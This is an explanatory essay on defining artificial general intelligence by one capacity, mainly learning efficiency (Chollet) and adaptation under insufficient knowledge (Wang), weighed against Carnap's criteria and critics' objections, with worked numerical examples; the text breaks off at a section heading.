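# Defining artificial general intelligence by a single capacity: learning, adaptation and the risk of oversimplifying

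## What it means to define AGI by a single capacity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that can handle many kinds of task, as a person can, unlike a calculator or a chess program, which handles one. Most people who use the term would accept that much, but they disagree about the rest. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that the release of its model Astra might mean AGI had arrived or was close. Musser pointed out that month, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that machines had met some older definitions several years before but still lacked faculties essential to others.

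Many definitions of AGI describe what a system must be able to do. Single-capacity definitions instead equate general intelligence with one ability, usually the ability to learn or to adapt to unfamiliar surroundings. They are attractive because they give researchers one thing to explain, build and measure, but they risk leaving out much of what people mean by intelligence.

### Where the term came from

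The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant machines that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take a human's place in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He thought consciousness was irrelevant. His definition includes learning, in the word "acquire", but only as one item among several, and it emphasizes replacing people at their work.

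The AI researchers who made the term popular did not know his paper. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence", and the book came out under that name in the mid-2000s. The editors could have used "strong AI", as the futurist Ray Kurzweil did, but they thought its opposite, "weak AI", was needlessly insulting to people who built systems such as the chess machine Deep Blue. "Strong AI" also already had a meaning in philosophy, where it concerned whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

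According to the computer scientist Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the founders of the field wanted machines comparable to the human mind, but mainstream researchers turned to practical tools after several large projects missed that goal. Researchers who returned to the old ambition used the word "general" to set their work apart. Wang adds that many who adopted the label believed a general-purpose system to be different in kind from a bundle of special-purpose ones. Goertzel liked the label's echo of the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Both ideas suggest a single underlying capacity, although Goertzel also concedes that no real system will ever be totally general.

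### Having a skill and being able to acquire one

Skill is how well a system does a particular task at a particular time, while the ability to acquire skill is how readily the system improves over time. Two programs might play a board game equally well today, one after twenty practice games and the other after twenty million. The first is more intelligent if intelligence is defined by learning, but the two are equally intelligent if it is defined by performance.

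Wang has a notation that makes the difference exact. Let *p* be a single problem that an agent meets and *a* its answer. Let *P* be everything the agent has perceived over a period and *A* everything it has done. On the view he calls Capability-AI, a computer C is like a human H if similar problems get similar answers:

*p*<sub>C</sub> ≈ *p*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>C</sub> ≈ *a*<sub>H</sub>

On the view he calls Principle-AI, individual answers need not match at all. The likeness lies in the function *F* that turns a whole history of experience into a whole history of behaviour:

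*A*<sub>C</sub> = *F*<sub>C</sub>(*P*<sub>C</sub>), *A*<sub>H</sub> = *F*<sub>H</sub>(*P*<sub>H</sub>), and *F*<sub>C</sub> ≈ *F*<sub>H</sub>

A table of stored answers could satisfy Capability-AI on any fixed set of problems but not Principle-AI, because nothing that happens to the table changes its answers. Wang thinks ordinary usage supports him, because people hesitate to call a program intelligent when it solves a problem by trying every possibility, even if the solution is perfect. He also sees a practical difficulty in defining AI by the problems that only human minds can solve, since each problem leaves that set once a machine solves it.

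### Learn or do, and over what range of tasks

Definitions of AGI also differ in the range of tasks they cover. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) plot the best-known definitions on two axes. One axis runs from systems that can *do* tasks out of the box to systems that can *learn* to do them. The other is scope, with four settings: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything humans can do that is important.

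The standard example of defining AGI by what a system can do is OpenAI's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers paid human work, regardless of how a system became competent at it. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had proposed much the same in 2005, using the jobs people are paid to do as the yardstick. Legg and Marcus Hutter also put achievement first, but included every computable environment. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. François Chollet focuses instead on learning, defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also emphasizes learning in a remark that the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

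Sorted by their wording, these proposals fall out as follows.

| Range of tasks | Learn | Do |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Hassabis, on the brain: can learn anything computable | Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments |
| Anything important | Goldfeder and colleagues: adapts to beat people at human tasks, and to useful tasks beyond them | – |
| Anything humans can do | Chollet: acquires new skills efficiently | Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult |
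| Anything humans can do that is important | – | OpenAI: outperforms people at most valuable work; Nilsson: does the jobs people are paid for |

The line between learning and doing is less sharp than it looks in a table. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested sending a machine into a random kitchen to make a cup of coffee. This tests performance, but the machine also has to learn where things are. Still, whether a person starts from learning or from performance can decide their verdict on the same machine. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI came with the first large language models (the systems behind chatbots), because people could ask them for an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, replies in effect that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the internet first. It would have read far less than a person and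 would learn better.

Researchers also disagree about scope. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human beings are general at all. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people, since a program that beats him is no longer hard to write. Hassabis's answer, given in the table, is that a brain could learn anything computable if it had unlimited resources. They reply that resources are always limited, and that with finite memory, time and attention people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. These claims can both be true, because Hassabis is describing an idealised brain and his critics an actual one. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much idealisation the word "general" should allow.

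Goldfeder and colleagues prefer "learn" for a practical reason. A definition by learning comes with a measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, while a definition by performance leaves its holder testing an ever-growing list. They find two faults in OpenAI's sentence, which their table of failed definitions contains twice, once under the wrong authors: it covers only work of economic value and so is not general, and nobody could finish assessing it. (OpenAI has not revised the wording so much as stopped repeating it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity and does not say what AGI is.)

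However, the advantage is smaller than it sounds, because speed of adaptation always depends on the tasks, and a system may learn languages quickly and juggling slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks to those with "utility", but they leave it to others to decide what that means. Anyone who defines it will have to decide which tasks count and by how much, a problem that definitions based on performance already have.

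### An old idea in psychology

Psychologists defined intelligence as the capacity to learn or adapt before the computer was invented. In a 1921 symposium in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, leading psychologists gave their definitions of intelligence. Walter Dearborn called it "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Rudolf Pintner defined it as the ability to adapt adequately to relatively new situations in life, and Herbert Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity".

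Others in the symposium disagreed. Lewis Terman, who had adapted the Binet test for American use, defined intelligence as abstract thinking, and Edward Thorndike defined it as the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact. V. A. C. Henmon included both the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge a person possesses, the same two things at issue in the later dispute about AGI.

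Woodrow's formula shows how much a single-capacity definition can leave open. It doesn't specify a range of capacities, so it gives no way to rank a child who picks up arithmetic quickly against one who picks up music quickly. It also doesn't specify a rate of acquisition or a way to measure the capacity to acquire. Finally, it assumes that this capacity is a single thing, which is an empirical claim.

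The founders of AI later differed in a similar way. Wang quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1976 looked for behaviour that suits a system's own ends and is "adaptive to the demands of the environment". Wang also quotes Marvin Minsky, who required only "the ability to solve hard problems".

### One capacity, one number, one test

Whether intelligence is one ability, whether one number can express it, and whether one test can reveal it are separate questions. Answering yes to any one of them does not settle the others.

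An IQ score is one number, but the tester calculates it by weighting and adding the results of many subtests. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares this procedure to scoring a decathlon. A decathlon total doesn't show that running and throwing are one ability. Psychologists who believe in a single general factor rely instead on the finding that people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the rest. Woodrow's formula, by contrast, names one capacity but gives no number or test for it. Goldfeder and colleagues name a capacity and a number, speed, but also give no test.

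In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined measurable intelligence as whatever intelligence tests test, intending this as a starting point that later observation might extend. He expected that summing the items on a test would cancel out the special ability each one needs and leave the common factor. He thus goes from a test to a number and from the number to a capacity, and each step needs its own support. Chen objects to the cancelling in particular, because how well it works varies with who wrote the test, the setting and who takes it.

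Definitions based on a single number tend to need extra conditions. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) describes a stage between narrow AI and AGI by how many settings a human still has to choose by hand before a system will learn, with zero as the ideal. Kriuk also requires the system to perform competitively over a diverse set of tasks. Without that condition, a program that had no settings and couldn't do any task well would get a perfect score.

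### Four claims about learning

People who connect learning with general intelligence may be making any of four claims, and evidence that bears on one can leave another untouched.

The mildest claim is that learning is a *sign* of general intelligence. Systems that learn well tend to be generally capable, so a learning test is useful evidence. But a correlation found in people may not hold for machines. Chen gives the example of IQ tests. Engineers have built programs specifically to solve IQ-test problems, and a high score from such a program is weak evidence that it can do anything else.

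A stronger claim is that learning is necessary for general intelligence. Someone can hold this and still require reasoning, memory, perception and more. A system that already does everything a person can do but has stopped learning is a hard case for this claim. Its defenders must either deny that the system is generally intelligent or argue that it could not exist because new tasks keep turning up.

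Calling learning *sufficient* means that a good enough learner is generally intelligent whatever else it lacks. A newborn child is a difficult case for this view, because it learns very quickly but can do almost nothing. Defenders may answer that intelligence is the potential to acquire skills, which the child will develop later. This answer is consistent, but it departs somewhat from ordinary use, in which people also call someone intelligent for what she can work out now.

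Only the claim that learning and general intelligence are *identical* yields a single-capacity definition. If they are identical, ranking systems by learning ability is the same as ranking them by intelligence. Identity implies that learning is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, but learning could be both without being the same thing as general intelligence. In a standard example from philosophy, every creature with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa, but hearts and kidneys are different organs.

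The Turing test shows how easily people mistake a condition for intelligence for a definition of it. Many people think the test defines a machine as intelligent if its conversation passes for a human's. Wang points out that Alan Turing offered success in his game only as a sufficient condition, and openly allowed that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and fail. Arguments about learning involve a similar mistake. An experiment may show that systems which cannot learn also fail at unfamiliar tasks. Someone then cites this evidence that learning is necessary for intelligence as if it showed what intelligence is.

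### What a good definition has to do

No experiment can prove a definition true, but some definitions are better than others. The usual standard for comparing them comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set four requirements for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The new concept should be *similar* enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the same cases, though Carnap allowed considerable differences. Its rules of use should be *exact*. It should be *fruitful*, meaning that scientists can state many general laws with it. And it should be as *simple* as the other three requirements permit.

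Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once covered more or less everything that lives in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called Piscis, that excludes sea mammals. Chen, who retells the example, concludes that a good definition may give up some similarity to the old concept to be more scientifically fruitful, as long as it can still be used in most of the old cases.

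Wang and Chen both apply the four requirements to intelligence. For Wang, similarity means that an average human being should meet the definition, since otherwise it describes something other than intelligence. The definition should not be so narrow that only a human being could meet it, which would rule out artificial intelligence by definition, or so broad that a sorting program qualifies. Chen shows that a definition can easily be exact and simple if similarity does not matter. Intelligence could be defined as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, or the speed of solving a thousand equations. Boring's definition is a more serious example, because it has served psychologists well but leaves infants, dogs and people who cannot read with no intelligence to measure.

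A definition oversimplifies when it gives up too much similarity to the original word for the sake of simplicity. In *Working Definition*, a page of the online *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang notes that this trade-off is common, since a more exact and simple definition is often less like the original word. Carnap ranks simplicity last of his four criteria and would let it decide only between concepts that are about equally fruitful, so simplicity alone does not justify a large loss of similarity. Zoologists had a better reason when they stopped counting whales as fish, because the narrower concept gave them better laws. Someone who reduces general intelligence to learning similarly needs to show that the definition gives predictions or explanations that a longer one would not have given.

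A single-capacity definition of AGI is exact only if it defines that capacity exactly. Chen lists "learn well" among the phrases that can mean different things for a person and for a machine, so replacing "intelligence" with "learning" does not by itself make a definition exact. "Memory" has the same problem, since an engineer can add more of it to a computer but not to a person.

The requirements do not by themselves determine which definition is best. Wang admits that researchers weigh them differently, and his own weighing leads him to define intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen applies the same four requirements to six definitions, including ones based on adaptation and learning efficiency, and prefers the ability to predict. But prediction alone could not account for how a system benefits from its predictions, so Chen added that ability to the definition,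 which then no longer rested on a single capacity.

Carnap met a similar deadlock over probability. His contemporaries kept criticizing one another's definitions, and he concluded that they were trying to define two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a statement and the long-run frequency of an event. He thought no broader concept covered both. The term "general intelligence" may likewise refer to two different things, the skills a system already has and its ability to learn new ones. If so, a definition based on learning could be an excellent account of the second and still be unsuitable for anyone asking about the first.

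## The view that intelligence is the efficiency of learning new skills

François Chollet, then at Google, made the fullest case for defining intelligence by learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) separates skill from the ability to acquire skill, much as Wang does, and writes a formula for that ability. He allows that other definitions may be valid and says he is not seeking broad agreement. He wanted to give researchers a quantity to aim at, because he thought they had been wrong to spend decades aiming at how well a program plays chess, Go or some video game.

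### How developers can buy skill

Chollet accepts that a person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because she must have learned the game, and the ability that let her learn it would have let her learn many other things. He doesn't accept this reasoning for machines, because a machine can reach the same level of play by a method that doesn't help it learn anything else.

A developer can write the knowledge a task requires into a program by hand. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but building it taught researchers how to make a chess program and very little about human thought. Chollet also imagines an engineer who works out how to solve a puzzle from an IQ test and writes the method as a program. The program can then solve the puzzle, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's.

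A developer can also raise a program's skill by adding data. Suppose a program keeps a table of game situations, each paired with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. How well it copes with novelty depends on its rule for judging similarity, which adding rows doesn't change. With enough rows, though, it will play any video game at any desired level of skill. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked much like this table. His example was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of Dota 2 and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

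Developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by giving a system unlimited prior knowledge or training data. He concludes that skill at a task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. He uses the same reasoning to answer the complaint that critics move the goalposts each time a machine succeeds. He thinks the critics had a point, because the intelligence behind a chess program, for example, lay in the people who made it.

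The argument is a strong warning about evidence, but it does not show that intelligence *is* learning ability. Someone who defines general intelligence by performance can accept everything in it about OpenAI Five and say that the system's fault was narrowness, since it played only part of one game. Chollet's answer is that a longer list of tasks does not help if developers know the list in advance, because they can develop each skill separately. That is plainly true of ten games. But suppose a system could do most of what people do, and its developers had produced each skill separately at enormous expense. Chollet would see only a large collection of skills, while his opponents would say that the developers had produced general intelligence. His argument does not settle which of them is right.

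### The parts of the measure

Chollet's formula compares what a system had to work out with what it started with and what training supplied. During training, the system responds to situations from a task, gets feedback and revises itself. It then produces a "skill program", which no longer changes and handles new situations without the system's help. For a neural network that plays a game, the training algorithm is the system and the finished network is the skill program. Chollet defines skill as the program's average score over all the test runs it might face, and attributes intelligence only to the system.

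Chollet borrows algorithmic complexity from computer science to measure knowledge in a common unit. The complexity *H*(*s*) of a string of bits *s* is the length of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed general-purpose computer. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself can print the results of a million coin tosses. The relative complexity *H*(*s*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>2</sub>) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s*<sub>1</sub> when given *s*<sub>2</sub> as input, so it is small if *s*<sub>2</sub> is a nearly finished draft of *s*<sub>1</sub>. Programs are strings of bits too, so relative complexity also measures how far one program is from another.

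Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill on a task, and let S<sub>0</sub> be the learning system before training. The system's priors, P, are the share of the solution that it already contains:

P = [*H*(Sol) − *H*(Sol | S<sub>0</sub>)] / *H*(Sol)

If the solution takes 100 bits from scratch and 90 bits with the system's help, P is 0.1. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a system that stores an encyclopedia but nothing useful about mazes starts a maze with priors close to zero.

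Experience, E, is the relevant information that training supplies. At each step *t* it is the amount by which the new data could shorten the path to the solution for the system as it then is, S<sub>*t*</sub>:

E = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [*H*(Sol | S<sub>*t*</sub>) − *H*(Sol | S<sub>*t*</sub>, data<sub>*t*</sub>)] / *H*(Sol)

Neither noise nor repetition of a lesson the system has already absorbed adds to E. Chollet compares two learners given the same hundred steps of training. One absorbs everything useful in the first ten steps, so only those ten add to its E. The other needs all hundred, so they all count. The same information can therefore be counted repeatedly for a slow learner, and its E can exceed 1.

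Generalization difficulty, GD, needs one more program. Call it Train: the shortest program that would have done perfectly on the training situations. GD is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both Train and the untrained system:

GD = *H*(Sol | Train, S<sub>0</sub>) / *H*(Sol)

Chollet defines generalization difficulty (GD) in words as the fraction of the solution that the training program "explained", but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained. He must have meant the formula, because he assigns a difficulty of zero to tasks on which the training program is already good enough for the test.

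His own example shows why the shortest program may not be good enough. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short rule that calls a point true if it is above zero fits both. But the rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have succeeded, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. Handling unexpected cases takes a longer program, and GD measures how much longer.

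What remains is for the evaluator to choose. For each task someone sets a threshold of skill, θ, that counts as solving it, and a value, ω, for how much solving it matters. The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ<sub>C</sub> *p*(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here C is a possible course of training and *p*(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the courses that bring the system to the threshold, so a system that reaches it half the time gets about half the credit. (A second version of the formula uses the highest skill each system can reach instead of a common threshold.) Setting aside value and luck, the score for one task is skill times generalization difficulty, divided by priors plus experience.

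### Two systems with equal skill

Take two systems that both reach the threshold on the same task, and set value and skill at 1 for each.

| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

By this measure, A is 13.5 times as intelligent as B, although a user could not tell the finished programs apart. Someone who watched the training might even have preferred B, which needed only a third as much experience because its makers had built in four fifths of the answer. A began with a tenth of the answer, got three tenths more from training, and still had to behave in ways that its training did not dictate.

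One task can have two difficulties because GD depends on the system as well as the task. Chollet defines it this way to discount whatever the developers anticipated. He does not draw out one consequence, which is that high priors limit GD. The untrained system alone leaves a share 1 − P of the solution missing (ignoring small constants), and adding Train cannot increase that share, so GD is at most 1 − P. A system with priors of 0.8 therefore cannot have a GD above 0.2, and could not score above 0.25 even if it needed no experience. Priors count against a system twice, by increasing the denominator and by limiting the numerator. In the example, the denominator accounts for a factor of 2.25 and the numerator for a factor of 6, so most of the gap between A and B comes from how new the task was to each system, and less from what people would ordinarily call efficiency.

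The score also has no ceiling. If GD stays at 0.6 while P + E falls from 0.4 to 0.04, the score rises from 1.5 to 15, and at 0.004 it is 150. The score is undefined when P + E is zero, which would mean that the system knew nothing relevant, received nothing relevant and succeeded by guessing. The factor *p*(C) gives some protection, since a lucky course of training that happens once in a million runs gets a weight of one in a million. But the final figure is an average over tasks, and one task with a tiny denominator can outweigh all the others. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests based on Chollet's definition, had the same problem in practice, so it limits the credit a system can earn on any one level for being more efficient than people.

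### What the number leaves open

Nobody can calculate I without first deciding which tasks count and how much. Suppose one system scores 1.5 on spatial puzzles and 0.1 on translation, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the two tasks have equal value, the first system is ahead, by 0.8 to 0.7. If the value of translation is doubled, the second is ahead, by 1.15 to 0.85, even though the scores on each task are the same.

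Chollet accepts this and calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". He argues that every kind of intelligence, including the human kind, has a limited range, and compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but that fitness doesn't extend to surviving on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when they look for the *longest* route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest point. For this reason Chollet rejects measures that try to cover all possible environments, such as Legg and Hutter's, and takes the human range as his standard. The choice is reasonable, but it means that the formula can't show which tasks belong to general intelligence,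 because the range of tasks is one of its inputs.

Complexity causes a more technical difficulty. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue with a former student, the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) points out that no program can compute *H*, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Computer scientists usually ignore this because changing the language changes *H* by at most a constant. But Chollet divides one complexity by another, and adding a constant to both can greatly change the ratio. In Gurevich's example, a task has a GD of 1/100 in one language, which makes it one of the easiest kind. In another language, where every complexity is a million bits greater, its GD is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, which makes it one of the hardest.

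Gurevich's change of language can narrow the gap between two systems' scores or even reverse their order. Suppose the solution is 100 bits long in the original language. In the new one, system A scores about 25,000 and system B about 11,000, so the ratio between them drops from 13.5 to 2.25. A system with P 0.1, E 0.5 and GD 0.9 beats one with P 0.1, E 0.4 and GD 0.5 by 1.5 to 1 in the original language, but loses to it by roughly 17,000 to 20,000 in the new one. The effect would fade for solutions far longer than a million bits, and Gurevich grants that an evaluator can fix one language with as little built in as possible. He concludes that algorithmic complexity is not important to Chollet's approach and serves it best as inspiration.

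Other researchers have looked for versions of the quantities that they could calculate. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) proposes one for GD. It measures how much information a learner needs in the form of inductive biases, which are any constraints that let a model generalize beyond its training data. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) also treats Chollet's difficulty as the bias a task requires on top of the data, but estimates it directly, whereas the earlier paper gave only an upper bound. Both papers address only GD, so an evaluator would still need figures for P and E. Chollet considers it generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full and advises comparing only systems with similar priors.

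Finally, Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information. If two systems learn equally well from the same data, they get the same score, even if one needs a laptop for a minute and the other a data centre for a month. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that might be added, and suggests that using little information often saves energy and avoids danger anyway. But an evaluator's choice of which to add, and how to weight them, could easily change how a brain and a machine rank against each other.

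### From a measure of intelligence to a definition of AGI

The 2019 paper treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, so it sets no threshold at which a machine becomes an AGI. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the ARC-AGI tests, uses humans as the threshold. Its page introducing the tests, *ARC-AGI Series*, defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The page rejects the definition based on economically valuable work, which it considers a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, defines AGI more fully as a system that can acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

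The word "any" adds a requirement of breadth that the formula does not contain. If a machine learned half of all human skills ten times as efficiently as a person and could not learn the other half, its average efficiency, which is what the formula measures, would be five times a person's. Under the new wording, it would not be an AGI. This is closer to what most people mean by "general", but the definition now has two conditions, how many skills a system can learn and how efficiently it learns them, and a system can improve on one without improving on the other.

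ARC Prize has also used other wordings. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on its competition, credits Chollet with defining AGI as a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves novel problems outside its design. This version omits the human level. ARC Prize (2025) had said in March of that year that AGI would arrive when nobody could find any more tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. Taken literally, that defines AGI by performance. A developer could close the gap by adding the missing skills through more training data or built-in knowledge, which Chollet warned about. The foundation sees the gap as a symptom of inefficient learning. That may be right, but the gap would then only be evidence about how efficiently a system learns.

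Chollet's formula assumed that a system wants to do well at its task, and he did not try to explain why it should. *ARC-AGI-3* divides the capacity into parts, defining intelligence as efficiency across exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with execution. Its test games come without instructions, so a player has to work out what counts as winning. In what the paper calls an "opinionated decision", it represents data, time, computation and risk by a single count, the number of actions a player takes. Reasoning between actions is not counted, so a model that deliberates for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that answers at once, provided their moves are equally good. Earlier tests in the series scored the share of puzzles a system solved. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the new count the series' first formal measure of learning efficiency.

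### Children, memorizers and crossing curves

Chen argues that this definition falls short of Carnap's requirements, mainly because it departs too far from the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". His most obvious counterexample is children. He writes that many studies show they learn better than adults, so if intelligence were learning efficiency, people would become less intelligent as they grow up.

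Children are not better at learning everything, which partly answers the objection. A six-year-old can't yet learn to draft a contract, and a task adds nothing to a learner's score if the learner never reaches the threshold. On tasks that both can learn, however, the formula puts adults at a greater disadvantage than Chen supposes. If an adult and a child learn a new card game, the adult, who knows similar games, might have a P of 0.5, an E of only 0.1 and a GD of 0.4, while the child has a P of 0.1, an E of 0.4 and a GD of 0.5. The adult needs a quarter of the experience but scores 0.67, while the child scores 1. Chollet could reply that he recommends comparing only learners with similar priors, and these two have different ones. But then the definition can't answer an ordinary question about who is more intelligent. He could also accept the result, but his definition would then depart from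 everyday usage, as Chen complains.

Chen next objects that machines can memorize hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, so if that is efficient learning, people are already far less intelligent than computers. This objection fails against Chollet's formula. When a test contains only items from the training data, the program that did perfectly in training also does perfectly on the test. Generalization difficulty (GD) is then zero, which makes the score zero however fast the machine learned. The formula also does not include clock time.

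Chen's deeper objection is that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning, whereas one student may reach 90 per cent quickly and then slow down while another starts slowly and overtakes. Suppose student A reaches 90 per cent skill after 10 trials and 99 per cent after 100, while student B reaches 90 per cent after 20 trials and 99 per cent after 50. If both have negligible priors and face the same generalization difficulty, and if experience grows in proportion to trials, then under the definition A is twice as intelligent as B at 90 per cent skill and half as intelligent at 99 per cent.

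Chollet does not assume a constant rate. He says that a fair comparison needs a fixed threshold of skill which all the systems can reach, and his formula includes one. This makes each comparison well defined but leaves open which threshold to use. Counting both 90 and 99 per cent still requires a choice about how to weight them. If reaching 99 per cent is worth *w* times as much as reaching 90, A's total is 1/10 + *w*/100 and B's is 1/20 + *w*/50. The totals are equal when *w* is 5. Someone choosing a partner for a casual board game would give the last few points a low value and prefer A, while someone training air traffic controllers would prefer B. Both preferences are sensible, but they depend on what the skill is for, which a measure of learning ability can't decide.

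Chen also claims that the definition presupposes unlimited data, computing power and time, and marks it down on simplicity for that reason. This misreads Chollet on data, since he objects to unlimited data. Chollet's formula divides by experience, so a system that needs endless data scores close to zero, and he asks that tests require only a human-sized amount of practice. Chen is closer to the truth about computing power and time. Chollet doesn't assume that they are unlimited, but the basic formula leaves them out, so a system could use any amount of either without penalty.

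One of Chen's smaller objections is still valid. He asks what learning efficiency could mean for the many real problems that have no correct answer. Chollet's framework covers learning from labelled examples as well as from rewards, but every task in it includes a function that scores responses. To measure how efficiently a person or a machine learned to write a eulogy or bring up a child, someone would first have to supply the scores.

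### Whether the measure captures intelligence

Gurevich doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though he finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. He adds that Chollet proves no theorems with his definitions, a fair complaint by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness.

Gurevich also asked Leslie Valiant about the definition. Valiant, a Turing Award winner with his own theory of a capacity he calls educability, replied that Chollet does have a model, and asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Chollet's likely answer is the human ability to handle tasks for which neither evolution nor upbringing prepared anyone, such as playing the piano or solving problems in linear algebra. That ability is real and worth explaining, but nobody can compute Chollet's formula, so nobody can check that it ranks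 people or machines by that ability. The evidence has to come from the tests based on the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the approach guards against mistaking high scores on familiar tasks for an ability to handle new ones, but may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and that people find them easy, so a machine that fails them has a real gap, which Aguilera Briones considers a reasonable reply. His criticism applies to the puzzles, which someone could drop while keeping the definition.

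A system that can no longer learn is a problem for this definition. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) describes a language model that reliably gives correct answers in some field. Its developers then fix its internal settings and make its computation fully deterministic, so that it can't learn. Ng still counts it as intelligent in that field, because he defines intelligence by the quality of what a system produces. Given examples of a concept, an intelligent system can generate further examples that a judge can't tell from the originals. For Chollet, the frozen model is a skill program, the product of an intelligence that lies in whatever trained it. Ng treats learning efficiency as a separate dimension, concerned with how a system moves from one set of competences to another over time. He notes that a system may produce excellent work and learn inefficiently, or the reverse.

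## The view that intelligence is adaptation with limited knowledge and resources

Wang would not call Ng's frozen model intelligent, however good its answers were. By his definition, an information-processing system is intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings despite having "insufficient knowledge and resources", and a model that can no longer change can't adapt. He might also doubt the training process that Chollet credits. In ordinary machine learning, a developer runs a learning algorithm on data and stops once it has produced a model, but Wang has in mind a system that keeps learning, piece by piece, for as long as it runs.

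Wang's idea came from a contrast between computers and minds. In the textbook account of computation, a programmer solves a problem by defining it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finding an algorithm for the mapping and running it on each case. This fails if nobody can define the mapping or has an algorithm for it, or if the algorithm needs more time or memory than the machine has. People face problems like these every day and manage reasonably well, and Wang defines intelligence as the ability to do so.

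### What "insufficient" requires

A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run the procedure. Wang assumes that an intelligent system normally lacks one or both, and turns this assumption into three conditions.

The system must be *finite*, meaning that its speed and memory are limited. This is true of every real machine, but Wang also requires the system to manage its limits, for instance by forgetting some things to make room for others.

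The system must work in *real time*. New tasks arrive while it is still busy with old ones, and a solution loses value the longer it takes. For example, a correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient if it comes too late for treatment.

The system must also be *open*, meaning that its senses and language restrict the form of its input but nothing restricts the content. Someone may tell it a fact that contradicts its beliefs, or ask for something it has never done, and it still has to respond reasonably.

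"Insufficient" is stronger than "limited". The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had already described people as rational within the limits of their information and time, and Wang acknowledges his influence. But a limited system can still have all the resources it needs if it is given only tasks it can already do. A pocket calculator has very little memory, but that is enough for arithmetic. The openness condition rules out restricting a system's tasks in this way.

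Wang argues that a system can solve a problem even if it lacked sufficient knowledge and resources when it started. His assumption that these are insufficient applies to the system's situation as a whole. Some tasks will be easy for it, but it can't count on having a procedure ready for the next one.

### A perfect timetable and a learner that makes mistakes

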